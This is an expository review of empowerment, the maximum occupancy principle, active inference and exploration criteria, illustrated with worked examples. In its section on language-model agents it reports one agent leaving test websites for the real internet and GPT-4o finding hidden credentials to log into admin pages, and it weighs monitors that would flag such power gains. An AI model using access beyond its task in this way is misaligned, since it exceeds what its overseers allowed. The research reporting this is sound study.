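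I(A;S′|s) ≥ H(A|s) + E[ log₂ q(a|s,s′) ].

For the switch that fails 10% of the time, a network that assigns 90% probability to its guess gives the exact value, 0.53 bits. One that assigns 70% gives 0.36 bits, and an overconfident one that assigns 99% gives 0.32. Better predictions raise the estimate towards the true mutual information, and the program can then adjust the action probabilities to raise the mutual information itself.

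This approach needs an agent that keeps trying things out. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates empowerment from recordings of other agents. It numbers different ways of behaving, called "skills", and defines empowerment as the largest possible mutual information between the skill's number and the state at a random later time. With 50 skills, empowerment can't exceed log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits.

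One network learns how likely each skill is to lead to each future state. It can learn this from recorded steps without the skill being run, because the future after a step consists of the next state and whatever follows from it. A second network adjusts the skills to make their futures easier to tell apart, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. As with the cart-pole, the calculation needs some noise, since two skills that follow almost the same path would otherwise count as completely different.

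The resulting maps look sensible. In a maze, empowerment is highest at junctions and low in dead ends. It drops sharply at the entrance to a teleporter that sends the agent to a random exit. For a four-legged robot with a ball, it peaks next to the ball and drops when the robot kicks it away. A robot arm's empowerment rises as it grasps a block and falls while it holds the block in the air, because it would lose control of the block if it opened the gripper. Garg and colleagues couldn't check the numbers because nobody can compute the true values in these environments. Four older methods, adapted to recorded data, gave much noisier or meaningless maps.

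They then used the estimate to help agents explore when rewards are rare. Rewarding empowerment directly could make an agent stay in the best spot, as the greedy agent did in the middle of its room. Their bonus depends on the highest empowerment reached during a run, so moving on doesn't reduce it. The bonus sped up learning or improved success for five combinations of task and recorded data, and made little difference in the rest. The rest included the ball task, even though the map there had clearly picked out the ball, so a good map of empowerment doesn't guarantee better exploration.

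Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, applies a method from language models to simulated robots. When the controller picks an action (the "reasoning" of the title), soft actor-critic proposes several, and the program favours those with the highest estimated empowerment. The agent can therefore change how much it explores from one moment to the next without first learning a new policy. Kobayashi reports better performance on complex walking and running tasks.

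### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model reads text and acts by writing text, for example to click on a link or call a tool. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures how much influence such agents have. It uses the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour, without maximising over possible behaviours, and calls this effective empowerment. A program learns to identify, among several alternatives, the text that the agent later saw, once with knowledge of the agent's action and once without. The more this knowledge helps the program, the higher the empowerment.

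In two small text games with known true values, the estimates ranked states nearly correctly, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and the agents' rewards also fell.

The evidence from realistic tasks is mixed. On three of four websites in a browsing test, models with more empowerment also earned more reward, but the test compared only four models. The fourth site, a shop, showed no such relation, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. With all the sites pooled, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.39. Measures of variety, such as visitation entropy, correlated less with reward, at between −0.04 and 0.16. In a customer-service test, better models actually had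 lower visitation entropy, because they made fewer different tool calls.

Two failures show that a model can have influence without being useful. One model left the test websites for the real internet in 40% of its runs on the Reddit tasks. This gave it a high empowerment score, but it failed the tasks. In the retail part of the customer-service test, where all the models did badly, small models invented invalid tool calls and got many different error messages. Because their actions affected what they saw next, they scored higher on empowerment than larger models.

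Song and colleagues also removed an agent's automatic login to a shop's administration pages and hid the username and password elsewhere on the site. GPT-4o found them and logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error. A monitor could use such jumps to detect when an agent gains new powers, without a list of forbidden actions. But the difference was statistically clear only for passwords, and the experiment tested only one kind of login, which is too little evidence to judge how many false alarms a monitor would raise.

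### Do people seek empowerment?

The main evidence comes from a study of nearly 30,000 players of the video game *Little Alchemy 2* (Brändle et al., 2023). Players start with four elements and combine them into as many as 720 objects. They preferred to make objects that would let them make more objects. This preference disappeared in a version without recognisable names, where players couldn't use their knowledge of the world to guess what an object might be good for.

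The result fits empowerment, but making new objects is also the goal of the game, so a player who only wanted to do well would have the same preference. The result also doesn't distinguish empowerment from path entropy, because combinations in the game have fixed outcomes and a useful object adds both more actions and more outcomes. A better test would have players choose between a tool with a few reliable effects and one with many random effects.

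Salge and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a control task more frustrating when they had little empowerment, and did better when they had more. This is weak evidence for a drive to seek empowerment, since poor controls would frustrate people even if they cared only about the task.

### Machines that empower people

An assistant that guesses what a person wants may guess wrong and work against them. *AvE* (Du et al., 2020) and *Learning to Assist Humans Without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) propose that the assistant could increase the person's empowerment instead. For instance, a robot that clears a blocked corridor helps someone whichever room they are heading for.

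Myers and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason, which Song and colleagues restate. If rewards are spread evenly over all states, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on a person's average reward. The argument therefore depends on people's goals being spread evenly over the things they can influence.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives an example in which an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment prevents them from getting what they want. The person has one of four goals and three steps in which to reach it. The assistant can either let them pursue their goals or block all four and give them a board with seven switches that do nothing useful. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives eight options a step and 9 bits of empowerment in total. Without it, they can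 reach one of four goals at one of three moments or reach none, which gives 13 trajectories and 3.7 bits. The assistant therefore chooses the board. Adding more switches or steps can widen the gap without limit.

The paper then considers goal revelation, which is the mutual information between a person's goal and what happens. It is never higher than empowerment. On the board it is zero, so an assistant that maximised it would not make the same mistake. But suppose a person has two possible goals and a device that delivers the right one 90% of the time and otherwise fails. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the wires so that asking for either goal delivers the other, the person never succeeds, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits because an observer can still work out what the person asked for.

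These cases were designed, like the traps for soft actor-critic, and they don't show how often empowerment misleads. The paper also simulates 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome is a possible goal. In 58% of them, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time, so the paper's comparison to a coin toss understates the agreement. But the simulation deliberately leaves out useless switches and swapped wires. Real surroundings contain many details that a person could influence but doesn't care about, so the agreement there could be much lower.

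The third option is to measure how likely people are to reach each possible goal. A high average chance of success guarantees high goal revelation and empowerment, but neither of those guarantees success. The paper proposes a related check for systems already in use. Suppose there are four possible goals, users reach the one they are pursuing 90% of the time, and sessions satisfy one goal on average, intended or not. A goal picked at random would then be met 25% of the time. Given the gap between 90% and 25%, goal revelation must be at least 1.37 bits out of a possible 2.

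To calculate this, someone has to list the goals and record which one each user was pursuing. That brings back part of the problem that empowerment was meant to avoid, because a list that leaves out what users care about can make a harmful assistant look good. The researchers don't recommend any of the three measures on its own as a safe objective for an AI system. Their model also includes only one person, whereas in a shared building, opening a door for one person may mean locking it for another.

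## Active inference and maximum occupancy with two uncertain food sources

An animal that ate from a bush yesterday doesn't know whether the bush has berries today. It can go and look, or stay at a bush it knows well. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Manolis Mylonas and Rubén Moreno-Bote compared three agents in a small simulated world built around this choice. One follows the maximum occupancy principle (MOP), one seeks empowerment, and one follows active inference, a theory in which agents act to avoid surprise.

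Avoiding surprise sounds like the opposite of seeking variety. Whether it is depends on what the agent finds surprising.

### Surprise and free energy

Active inference comes from the free energy principle, which starts from the fact that living things survive only in a narrow range of states. A fish spends its life in water, so being on a beach is both improbable and deadly for it. The surprise of an observation o is −ln P(o), and an organism that keeps its surprise low stays in the states where it can survive.

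The theory covers both perception and planning. In perception, the agent has a belief Q about something hidden, h, and chooses the Q that minimises its variational free energy:

F = D(Q‖P(h)) − E[ ln P(o|h) ],

where P(h) is what it believed before the observation and the average is over Q. For example, suppose an agent thinks a water tank is equally likely to be full or empty, and a gauge that is right nine times in ten reads "full". If the agent keeps its 50% belief, F is 1.20 nats. If it raises the belief to 90%, as Bayes' rule requires, F falls to 0.69. This equals the surprise of the reading, −ln 0.5, and no other belief gives a lower value.

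In planning, the agent has not made the observations yet. It therefore minimises expected free energy, which *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) splits into two parts:

G = D(P(o|a)‖c(o)) + E[ H(O|h) ].

Here, c(o) is how often the agent would like to make each observation. The first part, risk, is the divergence between the observations the agent expects and those it prefers. The second part, ambiguity, is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) points out that, despite its name, expected free energy is not an upper bound on surprise, whereas variational free energy is.

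Suppose the agent can read one of three gauges on the tank. One is always right, one shows "full" or "empty" at random, and one always shows "full" because its needle is painted on.

| Gauge | Risk, no preference | Ambiguity | G, no preference | G, prefers to see "full" 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Painted "full" | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

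An agent without preferences reads the accurate gauge, the only one that provides any information. *A Concise Mathematical Description* also shows that G equals minus the expected information gain, minus the average of ln c(o). The information gain is 0.69 nats for the accurate gauge and zero for the other two, so this formula gives the same three values of G. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) explains that the information can be about the present hidden state or the rules of the world.

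But an agent that prefers to see "full" picks the painted gauge. Designers can avoid this by defining preferences over states instead of observations, as Mylonas and Moreno-Bote do.

If the agent sees its full state, the ambiguity term disappears and only risk remains, according to *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020). Suppose the agent also prefers all N states equally. The risk of an action is then ln N − H(S′|s,a), so minimising risk means maximising the entropy of the next state. This is the MOP objective with α = 0 and β = 1, and it would attract the agent to the noisy room in the four-room grid. An agent that avoids surprise can therefore end up seeking variety if its preferences are broad enough.

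### Agents that seek the familiar

Surprise minimisation leads to the opposite behaviour if "surprising" means unlike what the agent has seen before. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) rewards an agent with ln p(s) for reaching state s, where p is a model of the states it has visited so far in the episode. The agent therefore minimises state-visitation entropy, which Hazan and colleagues' algorithm maximises.

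Such an agent can stay still if nothing in its world happens by itself, but if the world keeps changing, it has to act to keep its surroundings stable. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter against the weather.

To see why a shelter can be worthwhile, suppose there are four equally common kinds of weather and a robot has seen each of them five times. It estimates the probability of each state by adding one to every count, including the count for the inside of the shelter. Another step outside has a surprise of about 1.4 nats. The first step inside has a surprise of 3.2 nats because the robot has never been there, but the surprise falls with each further step. From the eighth step on, a step inside is less surprising than a step outside would have been, and after about 19 steps the total surprise is lower than if the robot had stayed outside. To choose the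 shelter, the robot has to look that far ahead and predict how its own probability estimates will change. SMiRL makes this possible by giving the policy the current parameters of the model p as part of the state.

Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL in games and on a simulated two-legged robot, without giving the agents any reward for the task:

- In Tetris, the agent learned to clear rows, because a filling board keeps producing new patterns. Berseth (2020), in *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, describes its play as nearly perfect and as good as that of an agent trained on the game's reward.
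- In the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs.
- In a maze with pursuers, it could reach a safe room only by going through doors whose positions changed from one episode to the next, so it had to accept more surprise at first.
- A robot sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge.

Agents that sought novelty did badly at these tasks. In Tetris, an agent rewarded for its prediction errors made increasingly varied piles of blocks instead of clearing them. On the cliff, it learned to jump off, which produced many different falls.

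Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they are unstable. In an ordinary maze, a SMiRL agent would have no reason to leave its starting cell, while a novelty-seeking agent would have to explore. The results therefore show that an agent learns skills from a drive when its environment makes that drive hard to satisfy. They don't show that avoiding novelty is better in general, and on a moving treadmill the robot did best with both rewards combined. The two rewards are compatible because the novelty reward depends on how badly the agent predicts the next state, whereas SMiRL's reward depends on how common that state has been.

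SMiRL also differs from active inference in that a SMiRL agent prefers whatever it has seen often, while a designer usually sets an active-inference agent's preferences in advance.

### Why the best policy can be a single action

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that active inference produces little variety even if its preferences are broad. In a fully known world, they write the expected free energy of a policy as

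G(s) = Σ π(a|s) [ D(p(s′|s,a)‖c(s′)) + γ E[G(s′)] ],

where c(s′) is the preference for state s′. Since G(s) is an average over actions, the agent does best by always choosing the action with the smallest term, just as a reward maximiser always chooses the one with the largest Q. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the last step. The only exception is a tie, where any mixture of the tied actions is equally good.

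Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms and wants to spend 60% of its time in the first and 40% in the second. Entering the first room has a risk of −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats, and entering the second has a risk of −ln 0.4 = 0.92 nats. Dividing its visits 60/40 gives an average risk of 0.67 nats, more than the 0.51 from always entering the first, so an agent that minimises risk never enters the second.

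This result is odd, because the agent prefers the 60/40 split. The formula calculates the risk of each action separately and then averages the results. If we instead compared the overall pattern of visits with the preferences, the 60/40 split would have zero risk. The difference between the two calculations is 0.67 nats, the entropy of the agent's choice. Subtracting action entropy from G therefore makes the 60/40 split the best policy.

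Kiefer replies to the determinism argument with just such a term. He cites a version of the theory called generalised free energy, which is the average expected free energy minus the entropy of the policy. Many active-inference agents choose in a way that fits this version, as in *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), where the probability of a plan is a softmax of its free energy. For single actions, the rule is

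π(a|s) ∝ exp( −d G(s,a) ),

where d is called precision and corresponds to 1/α. In the example, the agent takes the first door 55% of the time at d = 0.5, 60% at d = 1 and 98% at d = 10. The determinism proof is correct for an agent that strictly minimises G, but it doesn't apply to these agents.

A softmax makes the agent's present action random but, unlike MOP, gives no value to later choices. In the earlier fork, the left branch leads to one road and the right branch to four. If the agent prefers all places equally, both branches have the same expected free energy, so the softmax agent goes right half the time, whatever d is. A MOP agent with γ close to 1 goes right 80% of the time because it values the choice it will have at the junction.

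If the agent instead applies the softmax to whole plans, it also goes right 80% of the time, because four of the five equally good routes go right. So whether an active-inference agent seeks out places with many options depends on how its designer applies the softmax. The agent in the two-food experiment applies it to one action at a time.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also prove that, in a deterministic world, an agent that discounts the future and prefers all living states equally is the same as a survival-reward agent. In their four-room experiment, they gave the active-inference agent a very slight preference for cells with food, and it settled in one of them. We can infer little from this about how strongly it preferred food, because an agent that always takes the best action responds to any difference in value, however small.

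### Two sources that come and go

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's agents live on a 5 × 5 grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. They can move up, down, left or right, or stay where they are. Each step uses one unit of energy, a full source provides 15 units, and an agent can store at most 30. An agent with zero energy is dead and can only stay where it is.

Each source is either full or empty, with a 20% chance of switching at every step. The agent can see a source's state only when standing on it. Anywhere else, it observes "full" or "empty" with equal probability, regardless of the source's actual state.

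The agent therefore has to plan with beliefs. If it leaves a full source, its belief that the source is still full drops to 80% after one step, 68% after two and 61% after three. By the time it reaches the other source, eight steps away, the belief is down to 51%, so its memory of the first source is nearly useless.

A belief can take any value between 0 and 1, so the program rounds each one to steps of 0.1, which makes 121 combinations for the two sources. Together with 25 cells and 31 energy levels, they give about 94,000 agent states, few enough to compute a value for each. All three agents form beliefs in the same way, because minimising variational free energy in this world gives exactly Bayes' rule. They differ in how they choose actions:

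- The MOP agent maximises action entropy (α = 1, β = 0) with γ = 0.99, and its policy depends on its beliefs as well as on its location and energy.
- The active-inference agent minimises risk plus ambiguity, also with γ = 0.99, and chooses by a softmax with precision d. It prefers all living states equally and gives a dead state a preference of only one in a million.
- The empowerment agent looks five steps ahead and moves to where its actions have the most influence on what it will observe.

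The method in *Sophisticated Inference* searches a tree of possible futures, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. For their active-inference agent, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote rewrote expected free energy as a Bellman equation. This makes the computation grow only in proportion to the number of steps and lets the program compute the whole policy in advance.

### How the agents moved

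The MOP agent kept travelling between the two sources. It moved freely when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less. The empowerment agent went to one source and explored only the area around it.

The active-inference agent's behaviour depended on d. At d = 0.5 it wandered over most of the grid and lived for 539 steps on average. At d = 10 it spent 99.8% of its time on a single source and lived for 4,883 steps. Over this range, the entropy of its visits fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, equivalent to going from an even spread over 15 cells to one over two. The change was fairly abrupt. Half of the agents reached the second source at d = 1.6, compared with 5% at d = 2.5 and almost none from d = 3 upwards.

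The MOP agent's lifespan was closest to the active-inference agent's at d = 0.8, and their actions were similarly random, but they used the grid differently.

| | MOP | Active inference, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between the sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time two or more steps from the nearest source | 42% | 22% |

The MOP agent made more trips than the active-inference agent did at any value of d. Agents that act equally randomly can therefore explore different amounts. Even at d = 2.5, where the active-inference agent hardly ever left its source, the entropy of its actions when well fed was 60% of the maximum.

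Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that MOP achieves both exploration and survival, while active inference trades one for the other. The data support this for lifespans like the MOP agent's, but those are at the short end of the range. The agent with d = 10 lived about nine times as long as the one with d = 0.5. The agent that stays on its food is the better design for a robot meant to last.

### Food and information in the same place

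Staying at one source is also the best way to survive in this world, even for an agent with no interest in information. When the agent's source runs empty, walking to the other source takes eight steps and gives it about a 50% chance of finding food there, while waiting eight steps gives its own source an 83% chance of refilling at least once. A survival-reward agent would stay too, so we can't learn much about active inference in particular from the behaviour at high d.

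The objective gives the active-inference agent two further reasons to stand on a source. First, it gets a clear observation only there, which lowers ambiguity by 0.69 nats per step. Second, it doesn't know whether it is about to eat, so its next energy level is uncertain. With equal preferences, the risk term rewards this uncertainty by 0.50 nats per step if the agent saw the source one step earlier. In that case, standing on a source is worth 1.19 nats per step more than standing in an open cell, before counting the food.

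A MOP agent with β = 1 would also gain the 0.50 nats from uncertain energy. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set β to zero for simplicity, which removes this reason to stay near food. β and γ are free parameters, although they say that MOP has none to tune, and they show results only for β = 0. The gap between 13.3 and 3.8 trips could come from the ambiguity term, the uncertain energy or the value that only the MOP agent places on its later choices. Making both sources visible from everywhere would remove the difference in ambiguity between cells and show how much it contributes.

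The penalty for death also matters. If the agent's preference for being dead is one in a million, being dead forever should carry a penalty of 1,382 nats, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set it to 100, which makes a dead state 37% as desirable as a living one. When they tried 1,382, the agent became nearly deterministic whenever its energy was low, lived much longer and used much less of the grid. With no penalty, agents with a d below about 2.5 did better by starving, because death ended their exposure to ambiguity. A penalty of 100 lets the active-inference agent explore more than its stated preferences would, so it probably makes the contrast with MOP smaller. The lifespans match at d = 0.8 only with this penalty.

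Mylonas and Moreno-Bote report similar behaviour in a second version of the world, where a visit can change how quickly a source runs out. This adds little support, because in their table of settings a full source has a 20% chance of running empty at each step whether or not the agent is on it. Unless the table contains a misprint, the two versions are identical.

The empowerment agent had a clear handicap because its planning horizon was five steps and the two food sources were eight steps apart. When it was at one source, its calculation could not include any benefit from reaching the other. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote considered a ten-step horizon too computationally demanding.

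As in the 2024 comparison with empowerment, one of MOP's proposers helped to run the experiment, and the measures suit MOP. But Mylonas and Moreno-Bote acknowledge that only the two food sources in this world are uncertain, so an agent trying to reduce uncertainty has no reason to go anywhere else. They expect active inference to explore broadly in a world with many hidden variables.

That expectation depends on which form of the objective the agent uses. Ambiguity is low wherever observations are clear, even if the agent already knows what it will see. An agent that minimises only ambiguity could therefore stay in a well-lit room for ever. One that seeks information gain has a reason to move on, because the gain from staying falls as it learns about the room.

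### Entropy under a constraint

Kiefer argues that the three theories are more similar than they look, because each maximises entropy under a constraint. An empowerment agent seeks varied observations, but only those it can control. An active-inference agent keeps its beliefs and plans as open as it can while staying close to the states it expects to be in as a living thing. MOP, however, seems to have no constraint.

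In Kiefer's view, the constraint in MOP lies in the absorbing states, which have no entropy. But a real body decays when it dies, and its parts can then be arranged in far more ways than before. If an agent counted this as variety, death ought to attract it. MOP agents avoid death because their designers separated the agent from its surroundings and decided that only a living agent has choices.

We can test this with the earlier agent that has two safe actions and a fatal one. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, it chose death about once in a thousand steps. Now let β = 1, and suppose a dead body drifts at random among three states. The dead agent then gains ln 3 = 1.10 nats per step, as much as a living agent that uses all three actions equally. The agent has no reason to prefer life, so it chooses death a third of the time. If the body drifts among ten states, the agent chooses death about 75%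 of the time.

The objection is weaker at β = 0, the setting used in most of the experiments, because the decay of a body is not a choice and adds nothing to action entropy. But the agent's drive to survive then depends on the designer's list of actions, which plays the same role as the penalty for death in active inference.

The theories also differ in practice, despite their shared form. The agents with two food sources had the same body, the same beliefs and the same way of dying, but they moved differently because they valued different kinds of entropy.

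Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a small maze to connect two of the theories. Their group includes Karl Friston, who developed the free energy principle, and Daniel Polani, one of the researchers who introduced empowerment. The agent can go left, go right or look at a cue. One side, chosen at random, has cheese and the other has an electric shock. The cue shows which is which. Once the agent goes left or right, it can't leave that side.

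At the start, the agent's one-step empowerment is 1 bit. It has three actions, but left and right both lead to cheese or a shock with equal probability, so they count as one. Looking at the cue gives the agent 1 bit of information, and an agent that minimises expected free energy looks at it even if it plans only one step ahead. Left and right then have different, predictable results, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Wilson and colleagues conclude that an agent that minimises free energy gains empowerment without having it as a separate goal.

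This holds for the step they focus on, but on the next step the agent goes to the cheese, which is in a trap, and its empowerment drops to zero. An agent that sought only empowerment would stay at the cue and never eat. The increase also depends on how we describe observations. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its position, so left and right look different from the start and empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent sees the cue.

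## The alarm environment: when seeking variety teaches the agent little

In the maze with cheese and a shock, looking at the cue gave the agent both information and more control. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Scott Viteri, Laura Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Clark Barrett designed worlds in which an agent has to choose between evidence and some kind of variety or control. They worked out the best possible policies for a range of intrinsic rewards and examined how much agents following them would learn. In their examples, agents that maximise empowerment, surprise, visitation entropy or path entropy all pass up available evidence.

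### Imitating another agent's history

Suppose a closed box contains either a red or a blue ball. Agent A opens the box, and agent B flips a coin instead. A has explored better than B, because anyone who has A's history can produce a convincing history for B, but not the other way round. They can imitate B's history by flipping a coin of their own, whereas B's coin flip gives no information about which ball is in the box.

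Viteri and colleagues turn this into a general criterion. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if a program can convert A's history into a faithful imitation of B's history in every possible world. The program may use random numbers and takes both policies as input, but it isn't given the world that the history came from.

The error of an imitation is half the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and the real ones. If the ball is red, A's history always contains "red", while an imitation that guesses fairly contains it half the time, so the error is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 1/2. Guessing "red" more often would reduce the error if the ball is red but increase it if the ball is blue. The criterion uses the error in the worst world, so no program does better than 1/2.

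The first agent may take as long as it likes to collect its history. But the program has to imitate what the other agent would have seen from the beginning, including anything the first agent can no longer go back and check. Someone who uses the imitation instead of the real history to make a decision with payoffs between 0 and 1 loses, on average, at most the error.

Some policies can't be ranked by how well they explore. If an agent can read only one of two unknown bits, and reads the first with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2 for the first bit and s/2 for the second. Raising s lowers the first error but raises the second, so no policy explores better than any other, and none learns both bits.

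### The alarm machine

The machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action commits it permanently to inspecting or playing. If it inspects, it learns immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off. Playing doesn't reveal this, but it keeps on the display, which shows a digit that the agent controls and a random colour. After startup, display readings and alarm readings alternate, and the agent observes the alarm in both modes.

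A program can use an inspecting agent's history to imitate any other agent's. That history contains the startup answer and all alarm readings so far, and the display follows a known rule, so the program can generate the digits and colours. A playing agent's history is not enough to imitate an inspecting agent's, because however long the playing agent has waited in silence, the alarm could still ring later. Its history so far is the same as in a world where the alarm never rings, so any program has an error of at least 1/2 in one of these two worlds.

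Empowerment nevertheless favours play. At a display reading, the agent can choose between two digits, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. At an alarm reading it has none, even if it knows whether the alarm will ring, because it can't influence the alarm. A playing agent therefore averages half a bit per step and an inspecting agent gets nothing, however many steps ahead they look.

Rewards for surprise depend on what the agent expects. Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first alarm reading, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on. The table shows the average surprise in bits and the average information gain, which measures how much the agent's beliefs about the world change.

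| Reading | Inspect: surprise | Inspect: information | Play: surprise | Play: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| First display | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First alarm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Second display | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second alarm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Total over all time | 3 | 2 | No limit | 2 |

An agent that plays gets 1 bit of surprise from every reading of the display, although there is nothing to learn from it. The noisy room attracts agents for the same reason. The alarm readings also surprise the playing agent more, because it skipped the inspection that would have told it what to expect. For every discount factor between 0 and 1, the agent that maximises surprise always plays.

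A count-based bonus, which is smaller for observations that have occurred more often, leads to the same choice over any horizon of at least 64 steps. After inspection, nearly every reading is the same, so the bonus soon becomes small.

An agent that maximises discounted information gain always inspects. At γ = 0.9, inspecting is worth 1.68 bits and playing 1.27, because inspecting provides information sooner. Without discounting, both are worth 2 bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer inspecting.

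The tie shows how much the alarm example depends on judging the agent by its worst-case world. After ten silent alarm readings, a playing agent gives the alarm a 0.1% chance of ringing later. If it then guesses "never", it will be wrong on about one run in 2,000. Judged by average error, skipping inspection does little more than delay the agent's answer. The criterion gives an error of 1/2 because, for any waiting time, some possible alarm rings later. The worst case matters if an adversary sets the alarm, or if we don't trust the agent's initial beliefs.

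### Three states: TEST or RANDOM

The smaller examples have only two possible worlds, and the agent has only one chance to tell them apart. In the first example, an unknown bit is 0 or 1. From the starting state, the action TEST leads to state 0 or state 1, whichever matches the bit, while the action RANDOM leads to either state with equal probability. The agent then stays in that state permanently.

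The table shows the share of time spent in each state at γ = 0.9, averaged over many runs in the same world.

| First action | Start | State that matches the bit | Other state | Visitation entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEST | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.33 |
| RANDOM | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

If the agent chooses TEST with probability p, its visitation entropy is h(γ) + γ h((1 + p)/2), where h(x) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities x and 1 − x. The second term is largest when p = 0, so the policy that maximises this entropy always picks RANDOM, whatever γ is. The agent's history is then the same in both worlds, so the error is 1/2.

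On any single run, both agents see just two states. RANDOM scores higher only because it leads to different states on different runs, much like the mixture of policies that covered the row of three cells.

The result also depends on computing the entropy in each world separately. If the agent thought both bits equally likely and averaged its visits over the two worlds before computing the entropy, TEST would also give shares of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, and the two actions would tie. The agent would still not seek evidence, but it wouldn't avoid it either.

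### Five states: why the MOP agent reads a third of the time

The example for MOP is the choice between READ and NOISE in the noisy room, where an agent with α = β = 1 chose READ only a third of the time. READ leads to one of two states that reveal the bit, and NOISE leads at random to one of two other states. All four states are absorbing.

To see why, let p be the probability of READ. The agent collects nothing after its first step, so its total is

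h(p) + (1 − p) ln 2.

If the agent chooses READ with probability p, its path entropy in a given world is H(p) + (1 − p) ln 2. The first term is the entropy of its action, and the second is the entropy of the next state, which is random only after NOISE. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln((1 − p)/p) = ln 2, so path entropy is highest at p = 1/3. The three possible paths, one through READ and two through NOISE, are then equally likely, and path entropy is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats. If the agent always chose READ, its path entropy would be zero because it would follow only one path.

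The agent reads the bit a third of the time. When it picks NOISE instead, a program has to guess the bit and is wrong half the time, so the overall error is (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3. Setting β = 0 removes the attraction to noise, so the agent reads half the time and the error falls to 1/4. Action entropy alone still makes the agent choose both actions equally often, even though only reading reveals the bit.

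The version of MOP in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* gives the same 50% at any β. An agent that doesn't know the bit can't predict where READ will lead, so both actions now have two equally likely results. The agent therefore values uncertainty it could resolve exactly as much as noise.

All the final states in the example are dead ends, so knowing the bit can't help the agent. Suppose instead that the agent next chooses between two doors. One leads to a place worth 6 nats and the other to a dead end, and the bit indicates which is which. With β = 0 and almost no discounting, the choice of doors is worth ln(e⁶ + 1) = 6.00 nats to an agent that knows the bit and ln 2 + 3 = 3.69 nats to one that doesn't. A belief-based MOP agent would then read the bit 91% of the time. Such an agent values information only when it leads to more options later.

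This fits how MOP's proposers describe it. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote write that MOP has no "epistemic targets", or goals about what to know. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues defined the original principle for an agent that knows the transition probabilities, and such an agent would learn nothing new from READ. MOP therefore doesn't fail at its own task if it doesn't teach the agent about an unknown world. But Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also present MOP as a "rational account of exploratory and curiosity-driven behavior". If curiosity includes wanting to find things out for their own sake, the five-state example counts against that claim.

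### Which rewards pass the test

Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain always ranks a better explorer higher if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability. The same holds for the Brier reward, which adds up the squared changes in the agent's beliefs.

When there are finitely many worlds, the average error limits the error in each one. If there are 100 equally likely worlds and an imitation has an average error of 0.0001, its error in any single world is at most 0.01. The alarm machine has infinitely many worlds, some with a tiny probability, so the average error can be small even if the error in an improbable world is large.

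The absence of discounting matters too. Suppose one option reveals a single bit now, and another reveals that bit and a second one, both after ten steps. The second option teaches the agent more, but at γ = 0.9 its 2 bits are worth only 0.70 now, so an agent that discounts takes the first.

Some rewards for learning can lead an agent to choose the option that teaches it less. In an example with sixteen possible worlds, an agent can either see four unknown bits at once, or see three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The first option gives 4 bits of information and the second gives 3. But if the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's beliefs, seeing all four bits at once earns only 1.875, while seeing three separately earns 1 each, or 3 in total. The agent therefore prefers the second option.

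Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that passes for any set of worlds. They list histories that an agent might need to imitate, measure the error for each, and subtract a weighted sum of the errors from 1. No program can compute a score of this kind for every policy. For example, a policy might wait to inspect until some program has finished running, and there is no general method for determining whether a program will ever finish.

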